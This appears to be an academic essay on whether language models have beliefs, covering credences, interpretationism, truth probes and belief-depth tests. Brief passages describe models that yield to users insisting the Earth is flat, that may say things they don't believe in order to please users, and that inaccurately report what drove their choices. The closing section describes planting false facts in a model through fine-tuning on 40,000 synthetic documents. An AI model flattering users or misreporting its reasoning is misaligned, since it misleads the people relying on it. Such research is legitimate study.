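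Other objections challenge the idea that high credence is enough for belief. In a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak, you leave your iPhone in a room with Jake and Barbara, whom you barely know, and come back to find it gone. You know only that men are ten times more likely than women to steal iPhones. Your credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did, because you have no evidence about him in particular. Courts seem to agree, since they are unlikely to convict someone on a statistic alone.

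If Buchak is right, a credence of 0.98 may not be enough to justify a belief that the Earth is round, because the kind of evidence behind it also matters. Even if a language model has only statistics about what people write, that evidence may still be the right kind, because many of those people were reporting measurements and observations. Their agreement is therefore connected to the Earth's shape in a way that the theft figures aren't connected to Jake. In any case, Buchak's objection raises the standard for belief, so it doesn't support counting a credence of 0.005 as a belief.

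Cases like these lead some philosophers to dualism, the view that belief and credence are separate states and neither reduces to the other. One argument is that beliefs simplify reasoning. A person who believes that the shop is open can plan the afternoon without keeping track of every small chance that it isn't. Critics reply with what Jackson calls the Bayesian challenge. If acting on beliefs leads to the same choices as acting on credences, beliefs are superfluous, and if it leads to different choices, it seems better to follow the credences.

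Some dualists think that belief and high credence are distinct but always occur together. Others think that a person can believe something while having a low credence in it. If the second group is right, a model with a credence of 0.005 in "flat" could also believe that the Earth is flat. It could even hold that belief separately from its belief that the Earth is round, as the view called fragmentation describes. But the credence wouldn't show whether the model had the belief, so someone would need to find separate evidence of it.

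Richard Holton doubts that people have credences. Jackson quotes him as saying that "our core native epistemic state is that of simple, all-out belief". He thinks that creatures with limited memory and reasoning can't keep track of a probability for everything, so they settle most questions and reason from the answers. On his account, to believe something is to treat it as a live possibility and not to treat its negation as one. When people are unsure, they treat both the claim and its negation as live possibilities and plan for both. Holton calls this partial belief, and it needn't involve any numbers. Someone who partly believes that the Earth is round and partly believes that it isn't is therefore in doubt and has not accepted a contradiction.

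Part of Holton's evidence is that people handle probabilities badly. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy women. Most people find it hard to say how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The question is much easier when put in terms of 1,000 women. Ten have cancer and nine of them test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so the answer is 9 out of 98, or about 9%. Holton cites a survey of experienced physicians in which fewer than one in ten solved a problem like this when it was given in percentages, and about half did when it was given in numbers of women. He argues that if people reasoned with credences, the percentages should be easier, because they supply the degrees of confidence that the calculation needs. The results suggest that people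 do explicit arithmetic about probabilities instead.

This is decent evidence about how people solve such problems, but weaker evidence that they lack degrees of confidence altogether. Holton limits the claim to explicit beliefs. His point about limited memory also doesn't carry over easily to a language model, which computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. If he is right about people, though, they usually ignore small probabilities. Holton gives some probability to a meteor strike tomorrow and makes no plans for it. A believer who ignored the possibility of a flat Earth in the same way would believe that the Earth is not flat.

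### A credence of 0.01 and a belief in a 1% chance

Holton's account relies on the distinction between having a credence of 0.01 in a proposition and believing that the proposition has a 1% chance of being true. The belief is about a different proposition, one that mentions a chance, and a person may hold it with great confidence. This distinction matters whether or not Holton is right about credences.

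You can have a degree of confidence in something without having a matching belief about its probability. If you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, your credence that it will land heads is 0.5. Yet you don't believe that it has a 50% chance of landing heads, because you know that the chance is either 0 or 1. Similarly, someone with a credence of 0.01 that the Earth is flat needn't think that it had a 1% chance of turning out flat, since its shape is not a matter of luck. Frankish adds that children and animals seem to be more confident of some things than of others, although they have no concept of probability and so can't have beliefs about it.

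Beliefs about chances also don't conflict the way beliefs about outcomes do. In the 100-ticket lottery, a person can believe of every ticket that it has a 99% chance of losing and still believe that one ticket will win. All 101 beliefs are true. According to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, people fully believe that a given ticket is unlikely to win, rather than believing to a high degree that it will lose.

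Some philosophers argue that all credences are beliefs about probability, so being 90% confident of rain is just believing that the probability of rain is 90%. Jackson calls this the belief-first view, and notes that the most plausible version concerns how probable something is given the evidence. This is the only account on which the premise "a credence is a belief" is literally true. On this account, a model with a credence of 0.005 in a flat Earth would believe that the probability of a flat Earth is 0.5%, which is compatible with believing that the Earth is round.

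## Whether a language model has beliefs at all

A credence of 0.98 in a round Earth can amount to a belief only if the model can have beliefs, which is the argument's fourth premise. The simplest case for this premise is that language models reliably answer factual questions, so they know things about the world, and to know something is to believe it. Hofweber and colleagues find this too quick, because a model might carry information that lets its users know things without knowing them itself. People learn about the world from dictionaries, and can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

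Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) open *Defining Knowledge* with the question of whether GPT-4 truly "knows" the Earth is round. They asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current models don't know things and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. In both groups, more people thought that a language model could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists) than thought that current models do. These are opinions from 2024 about much weaker models than today's, so they mainly show that the experts didn't agree.

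Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Fierro and colleagues give two definitions of belief. On the looser one, a model believes a proposition if its confidence in it is high compared with its confidence in the alternatives. A model with a confidence of 0.98 in "round" and 0.005 in "flat" would believe only that the Earth is round. The stricter definition adds that the model must believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that implies its negation. When they tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so on the stricter definition the model didn't believe that platypuses are mammals.

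Many people would give the same three answers, and nobody believes everything their beliefs imply. The stricter definition also makes contradictory beliefs impossible. A system highly confident both that the Earth is round and that it is flat would believe neither, because each claim implies that the other is false. This suggests that the definition describes an ideal believer rather than an ordinary one.

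### Belief and truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model has no beliefs even if its internal states represent the world. Their first premise is that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Suppose someone falsely believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant. The belief might give them confidence in the kitchen, but it is still defective because it is false. Imagining the same thing is not defective. A state that isn't defective when it is false may be a representation, but it is not a belief.

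Their second premise is that the only standard for a base model's states is whether they lead to good predictions of the training text. This applies even if the model has developed an internal picture of the world. If a simple, inaccurate picture predicted the text better than an accurate one, the inaccurate picture would be working as it should.

But similar reasoning seems to imply that people have no beliefs, because evolution, in Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison, selected human minds for reproductive success. If human perception and memory could still acquire the function of tracking the truth, so could some of a base model's states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, whose words are easier to predict for a model with some internal grasp of physics. So anyone making the argument needs a reason to treat evolution and training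 differently, and it is not obvious what that reason would be.

Hofweber and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favours internal states that help make the answers truthful, and those states can become beliefs. They think the same could happen in a model that receives images from a camera, or in one trained on text that its developers chose because it was true. Text that just happened to be mostly true would not be enough, because whether a state is a belief depends on what it is supposed to do.

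But raters can only reward what they think is true, so training might only give the model's states the function of matching the raters' opinions. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection and leave it open, noting that philosophers have similar doubts about whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how the world appears. Similarly, parents and teachers correct what they take to be children's mistakes, and we don't conclude that children only have beliefs about what adults think. The objection matters most where raters share a mistake, and very few raters are mistaken about the shape of the Earth.

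On this account, a base model cannot believe both that the Earth is round and that it is flat, but a post-trained model might. A base model learns from text that contradicts itself, and Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to demand that it be consistent. People have to be consistent because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts. A base model that continues an astronomy lesson with "round" and a rant with "flat" is therefore arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, and has no beliefs that could contradict each other. A model trained for truthfulness may believe that the Earth is round, and if it also believed that the Earth is flat, it would violate the demand for consistency, which does apply to it.

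### Checking claims against the world

Some researchers think that training a language model to be truthful is not enough to give it beliefs. They hold that having beliefs requires being able to tell truth from falsehood, and so having some way of discovering that one is wrong and changing one's mind. A language model on its own has nothing to compare its predicted words with, so in their view it has no beliefs, though it may contain information as an encyclopedia does. They regard saying that such a model "thinks" the Earth is round as harmless shorthand, like saying that a satnav thinks the car is in a field.

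A person who doubts that the Earth is round can watch a ship disappear over the horizon hull first, or look at the Earth's shadow on the Moon during an eclipse. A model without tools can't make such checks, but today's models usually run inside larger systems that can check some claims. A system with a search tool can look up a claim and correct it. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software over many steps, detects a mistake when a test fails. A camera also helps, provided that the system's words depend on what is in the picture. A system that reports a cyclist whenever it sees a cycle lane isn't checking whether a cyclist is there.

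People who hold this view accept that the word "belief" becomes less misleading as a system gains such abilities. They remain cautious because these systems learn language very differently from people, who learn it by talking to others in a world they share. It's unclear how much that difference should matter. If belief requires being able to find out that one is wrong, a system that searches for evidence and corrects itself meets that requirement, however it learned language.

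The argument is also weaker than it looks when applied to a model without tools. Most people have never checked the shape of the Earth and believe what they learned from teachers and photographs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model's states also have causes in the world, because cats cause people to write about cats and their writing shapes the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it, and that you can be obliged to do only what you are able to do. A chatbot's stored numbers stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to give anything up. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation, though they lose what they have learned when it ends. Helton's argument would then allow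 beliefs active during a conversation, but perhaps not beliefs stored in the model.

If having a belief requires checking claims against evidence, a language model on its own has no belief about the Earth's shape, even if it gives some probability to "flat". A system that can look the question up is a better candidate for having one, and it would find overwhelming evidence that the Earth is round. If it kept saying both "round" and "flat" whatever it found, that would be a reason to doubt that it was checking its claims, and so to doubt that it had beliefs.

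### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Smolin and Wilder quote a 2025 definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which says that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are predicted well enough by the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sun and want shade, and the interpreter needs to see more of their behaviour to tell which.

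Applied to language models, the argument has two premises, that interpretationism is true and that models' behaviour is predictable in this way. Neither premise is about consciousness or what goes on inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without creating anything new. A difficulty for this idea is that models can introduce new names for new things. This would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions, which interpretationism allows. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism also allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and intentions.

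Critics think that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. We can predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to tell us so. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs to a thing must explain its behaviour *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. Anyone who knows what a thermometer is for can already predict what it will show, so the attribution adds nothing. Even with this restriction, *AI Wellbeing* concludes, all viable versions of interpretationism imply that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires.

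A further difficulty is that any behaviour fits some set of beliefs, if the beliefs are strange enough. A model that says "round" in the morning and "flat" in the afternoon might believe that the Earth changes shape at noon. Wilder, Smolin's co-author, discusses this problem in a blog post on the psychology of language models. He sees no way to avoid measuring a system against what a rational agent ought to believe, given its information and purposes. He also notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

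Interpretationists attribute beliefs by a rational standard, which makes it hard for them to accept that a language model believes both that the Earth is round and that it is flat. Suppose that a post-trained model answers "round" to a plain question and writes "flat" when someone asks it for a flat-Earther's speech. The better explanation is that the model believes the Earth is round and is doing what the user asked. This explains the outputs as well as attributing both beliefs would, and it also predicts that the model will go back to "round" once the speech is finished. Attributing both beliefs would only start to make sense if the model acted on "flat" in some situations and on "round" in others, and no explanation of this kind was available.

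### A test with one number per case

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether nine models are predictable in the way interpretationism requires. They used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials from a social science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in condition A or condition B.

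Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose the standard for deciding. The other 12 covered four standards, each expressed in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. A second said that missing a case of the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. All three call for the same decision, because the bet breaks even at a probability of 20% (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0).

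The hypothesis was that a single number per case, z, lay behind all 16 answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and Smolin and Wilder interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each type of decision, they assumed a relationship that can be written as:

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^b

The odds of a number x are x/(1 − x). Here t is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and b measures how sharply its behaviour changes around that threshold. Suppose t is 0.2 and z for some patient is 0.1. The odds of t are 1/4 and the odds of z are 1/9, so the odds of z divided by the odds of t is about 0.44. If b is 1, the model will recommend screening about 31% of the time, even though z is half the threshold. If b is 5, it will do so about 2% of the time, which is close to following a fixed rule.

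Nobody can observe z directly. Smolin and Wilder fitted the thresholds and other parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured success partly by the concordance index, which is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For the same models, the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in answers (R-squared).

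Scores broadly followed the models' general capability, and less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference. The most capable models also passed a harder test, in which Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationship on two of the three kinds of problem and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three ways of setting a standard. The predicted rankings were still nearly perfect, and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

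Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording, often requiring a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, but not ones held directly as probabilities. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which should be at least as coherent as Terra if the trend holds.

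This is good evidence for the interpretationist's second premise, at least for problems like these. A sceptic can accept this evidence and still deny that z is a belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. For example, a kidney-risk calculator might compute a probability from a patient's age and medical history and compare it with a threshold. It would pass the kidney part of the test perfectly, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could use Dennett's reply here, because the calculator's formula explains its behaviour better than attributing beliefs does, whereas nobody has a comparably simple formula for a language model that also answers questions about werewolves.

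Another reservation is that every prompt contained the evidence and an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. The model may have formed a new estimate each time, and the estimates may have agreed because the evidence was the same. That would show that a model judges consistently, but not that it holds a belief from one prompt to the next. A model learns the shape of the Earth in training rather than from evidence in the prompt, so these results don't directly show how coherently it would act on what it learned.

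No outcome of the same method would count as a model believing both that the Earth is round and that it is flat. If the method were applied to "the Earth is flat", a model that consistently rejected bets on a flat Earth and gave the claim a low probability would get a single low value of z. A low degree of belief in a flat Earth is not a second belief held alongside the belief that the Earth is round. If the model's answers were too inconsistent for any single number to account for them, the test would count against describing it as having any belief on the matter.

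### Representations and dispositions to act

Many philosophers think belief requires more than predictable behaviour. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a believer must have an internal state that represents what it believes and helps produce its behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief involves some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they ask whether language models have both.

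They are confident about the representations. Their main example is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. A separate program could read the state of each of the board's 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers excluded all games with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the model played those games just as well, so it had not merely memorised games.

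Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. A chatbot only produces text, but they don't regard this as a serious obstacle, because a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails, so it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the state of the code. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and they often start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their training may also have given them a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than a unified set of goals.

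Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a small change in a question leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as acting on stable beliefs and goals. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. They find the evidence inconclusive.

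On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Suppose an agent wants to save fuel by planning the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. On a globe, the route crosses the far south of the Pacific. On the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, the shortest line passes through the northern hemisphere. An agent that believed in a flat Earth would therefore choose the northern route. We have no reason to expect a language model to make that choice just because it assigns a small next-token probability to "flat".

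Eric Schwitzgebel takes the emphasis on dispositions further. He thinks that to believe something is to broadly speak, act and form expectations as people with that belief typically do, whatever the underlying mechanism. Someone may fit this pattern only in part, for example by sincerely saying that a spider is harmless but refusing to pick it up. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between, and thinks there need not be a yes-or-no answer to whether the person believes the spider is harmless.

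Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found something similar in four families of fairly small models. The models had to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. Each model also named the attribute that had mattered most to its choice. Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its choices in 400 problems, then used the weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the model named the attribute that mattered most according to the weights in only 61% of cases.

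Some of the mismatches were near-ties between two attributes, but in others the models seem to have been wrong about which attribute mattered more to their choice. Across 314 cases in which the two attributes differed, removing the information about the attribute picked out by the weights changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. Freedman and Toni describe this as a weak form of "superficial belief", in which a model acts as if it had certain priorities but can only partly report them.

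A model that is inconsistent about the Earth could also be described as an in-between case. Suppose it answers plain questions with "round" and plans flights for a globe, but agrees with a user who spends an hour insisting the Earth is flat. A dispositionalist could say it mostly, but not fully, believes the Earth is round. This seems more accurate than attributing two complete beliefs, since the model has few of the dispositions that go with believing in a flat Earth. A representationalist would object that the same pattern could come from a firm belief combined with a habit of giving in to users, or from no belief at all, and that behaviour alone won't always show which.

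### Does a model's assertion express a belief?

When a person says that the Earth is round, we normally assume they believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence could be true, since it often rains without people knowing it. A common explanation is that when you assert something, you present yourself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half conveyed. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

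In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models understand this. They attributed 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", to a speaker called Robin. Each statement came in three versions, ending with "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Almost all the models judged, as people do, that sentences ending with "but I don't believe that" made less sense than those ending with "but that's okay" and more sense than those ending with "but it isn't". Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin read the statement from a worksheet and then added her own comment, the models accepted "but I don't believe that" more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off.

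The models therefore respond to whether someone is asserting a sentence or only reciting it. But they don't appear to work this out from the speaker's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in various situations, and separately which situations she might be in, given what she had said. The two sets of answers often conflicted. For example, many models judged that Robin would not say the odd sentence if she had evidence for the statement but believed the opposite, yet gave that situation as a possible reason for her saying it. Reasoning made such conflicts more common. In their written reasoning, models often recalled the paradox as a known rule, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time.

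All the questions were about Robin, so the study shows that models can apply a rule about what assertions convey, not that their own statements express beliefs. A system could learn that rule from philosophy articles without having any beliefs. The distinction between asserting and reading aloud is still useful for the claim about the Earth, because a base model that continues a flat-Earth rant with "flat" is doing something closer to reading from a worksheet than to asserting that the Earth is flat. Even if the model had beliefs, its output would be poor evidence that it believed this.

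## Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's output can be poor evidence of what it believes, so researchers have also looked for beliefs in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They have an advantage over psychologists because they can read every activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same prompt on a model that has no memory of the last attempt.

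### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that is separate from the language model. To train one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and save the activations for its last word at one layer (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). They use the last word because each word receives information only from the words before it. In "The earth is round", the activations for "The" contain nothing about the Earth's shape, while those for "round" can draw on the whole sentence.

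The probe receives only these activations, not the sentence, and outputs a number from 0 to 1. Researchers train it to output numbers near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. They then test it on new statements, preferably about subjects not used in training.

Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a reading between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher readings. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe by Bürger and colleagues that correctly classified 94% of a set of clearly true or false statements. It used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, so information about a statement's truth is available well before the model produces its next word.

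The model may not use this information, so finding it is not the same as finding a belief.

The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. Researchers need statements with settled answers, and most of the true ones are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. "The Earth is round" has all of these properties, so a probe that detected any one of them would give it a high reading.

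### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a probe gives "the Earth is round" a reading of 0.97 and "the Earth is flat" 0.04.

**Accuracy** requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The reason is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder subjects such as monetary policy. The shape of the Earth is a suitable test question, and the example readings pass. A model could still have false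 beliefs about other subjects, but researchers would need to show that a probe works on true beliefs before they could trust it to find false ones.

**Coherence** requires the readings to roughly obey the rules of logic or probability. In the example, "the Earth is not flat" should get about 0.96. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change its reading much, and the probe should work on combinations such as "the Earth is round and Paris is in France". Coherence alone can't identify beliefs, because a probe could pass by detecting what is true in a flat-Earther's consistent but false picture of the world.

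**Uniformity** requires the same way of reading the activations to work across subjects. If one direction separates true from false statements about planets and an unrelated direction does so for cities, the representation isn't uniform. Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on settled questions and use it on unsettled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. They regard this standard as partly practical, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that today's probes read badly but better tools would pick up.

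**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. For the Earth, they could push "the Earth is flat" towards truth and see whether the model then routes flights from Santiago to Sydney through the northern hemisphere.

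Use is the hardest standard to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A model can use accurate information to deceive people as well as to inform them. For example, a model writing a convincing speech for a flat-Earther may rely on the information that the Earth is round to work out which objections to answer.

The reading of 0.04 for "the Earth is flat" is not a second, fainter belief, just as a low credence is not. A probe would support the claim that the model believes both only if it gave high readings to both sentences. Those readings would be incoherent, so researchers would first suspect the probe. The case for contradictory beliefs would be much stronger if the probe was coherent on nearly everything else and changing the model's representation of either sentence changed what the model did.

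### Early probes and the word "not"

It is reasonable to suspect the probe, given how early probes performed. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data, and the probes usually did well.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and got similar results. The probes were between 81% and 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than the score of about 50% expected from guessing.

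A score below chance suggests that the probes were partly ignoring the negation. A probe that ignored it completely would be wrong about the negated version of every statement it had classified correctly, so it would score about 18%. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on the original scientific facts together with 550 negated statements about companies. These scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

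Such a probe could give high scores to both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is not round". Anyone who trusted it would conclude that the model held contradictory beliefs, when the error was in the probe.

Burns and colleagues had tried a different method, which didn't need labels for which statements were true. They looked for a direction that gave a statement and its negation opposite readings, as coherence requires. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too, and argued that many properties besides truth would satisfy the same condition.

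Later results are better but mixed. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested two open models on more realistic statements and only partly confirmed earlier findings. Probes still had trouble with statements based on models' own answers. *how well do truth probes generalise*, a forum discussion, compares three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and reports that probes generalised better in larger models. The suggested explanation is that small models mostly represent surface features of a text, while larger ones also represent more abstract properties such as truth. If that is right, we can infer little about today's much more capable models from the failures on LLaMA 30b.

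### Testing all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards. The heads in the title are attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on single heads and on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on.

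Large models did well on accuracy and on use, since pushing their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what they did. Uniformity depended on the probe's training data, and probes trained on varied statements found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was the weakest result, which Mendozza and Søgaard call moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

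These results are better evidence for beliefs than accuracy alone, because they connect the information in the activations to the model's behaviour. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to models on functionalist accounts, which hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness, so they could accept every result and still deny that a base model has beliefs.

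The weak result on coherence matters most for the claim about the Earth, because believing that it is both round and flat would be a failure of coherence. A moderately coherent model could have such conflicts. But the result measures coherence overall, so a model could also get it by being slightly incoherent on many obscure statements while representing the Earth's shape consistently. Some of the incoherence may also come from the probes, as it did in 2023.

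### Why a text predictor would track the truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model trained only to predict text separates true statements from false ones because false statements tend to occur together, an idea it calls the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. In the paper's example, a text begins "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax". A model that recognises this as false can predict that more falsehoods will follow, and raise the probability of "and that the Earth is flat".

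They looked for this pattern in 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were labelled false, but two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a concert did not take place would contain an event labelled false but no false statement.

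The main evidence comes from very small models trained on artificial data. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "The capital city of France; Paris; Churchill's nationality; British". In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model could therefore use the first attribute to predict whether the second would be correct.

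Suppose that ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 possible attributes, as in the main experiment. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first attribute was correct should always give the correct second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/512 ≈ 0.99.

After a false first attribute, the second is correct only about one time in 512, so this model is badly overconfident. Tracking truth would correct the error. With a large number of possible attributes, the average improvement in prediction, measured in bits, approaches

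H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The models learned in two phases. They memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and they then confidently predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the models became less confident after a false first attribute. When more of the examples were true, this separation took longer to appear, and when all of them were true, it didn't appear in these models.

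The signal comes from comparing the attribute in the text with the one the model has memorised. In a simplified version of the model, the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute partly cancel, so a true pair leaves a smaller total than a false one. The model then rescales every total to the same length. For a true pair, this amplifies what remains, including the prediction of the second attribute, and makes the model more confident.

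Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable when the test sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. They then shifted the activations at one layer in the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The model's truth signal therefore seems to affect how much it relies on what it has memorised.

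If the hypothesis is right, a higher probability for "flat" after a moon-hoax sentence is a sign that the model has recognised the sentence as false, not that it has become more inclined to believe in a flat Earth.

The small models, however, were trained on random false attributes, so the most they could learn from one falsehood was to be unsure about what came next. Real falsehoods are much more predictable. People who deny both the moon landing and the roundness of the Earth usually say the Earth is flat, so a model also has to learn which falsehoods go together. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real false claims have a distribution of their own, and that the mechanism they found is probably only one of several ways a truth signal could arise.

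"Truth" in these experiments also means only the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training text. A model trained mostly on flat-Earth writing could develop the same kind of signal with "flat" classed as true. Most authors correctly write that the Earth is round, so we can't tell from a probe's reading for "round" whether the model is tracking the truth or what most authors write.

### Planting false facts

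Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then check whether the model has adopted it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model.

Slocum and colleagues' most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. They began by describing a world in which a false claim is true, including background and consequences. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained the target model to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with putting the false claim in the model's instructions and with directly editing the stored numbers associated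 with a fact.

They measured what they call belief depth in three ways.

- **Generality** is whether the model applies the claim beyond direct questions about it. A model that believes in the higher baking temperature should use it when writing code for a smart oven, and should take it into account when estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.
- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
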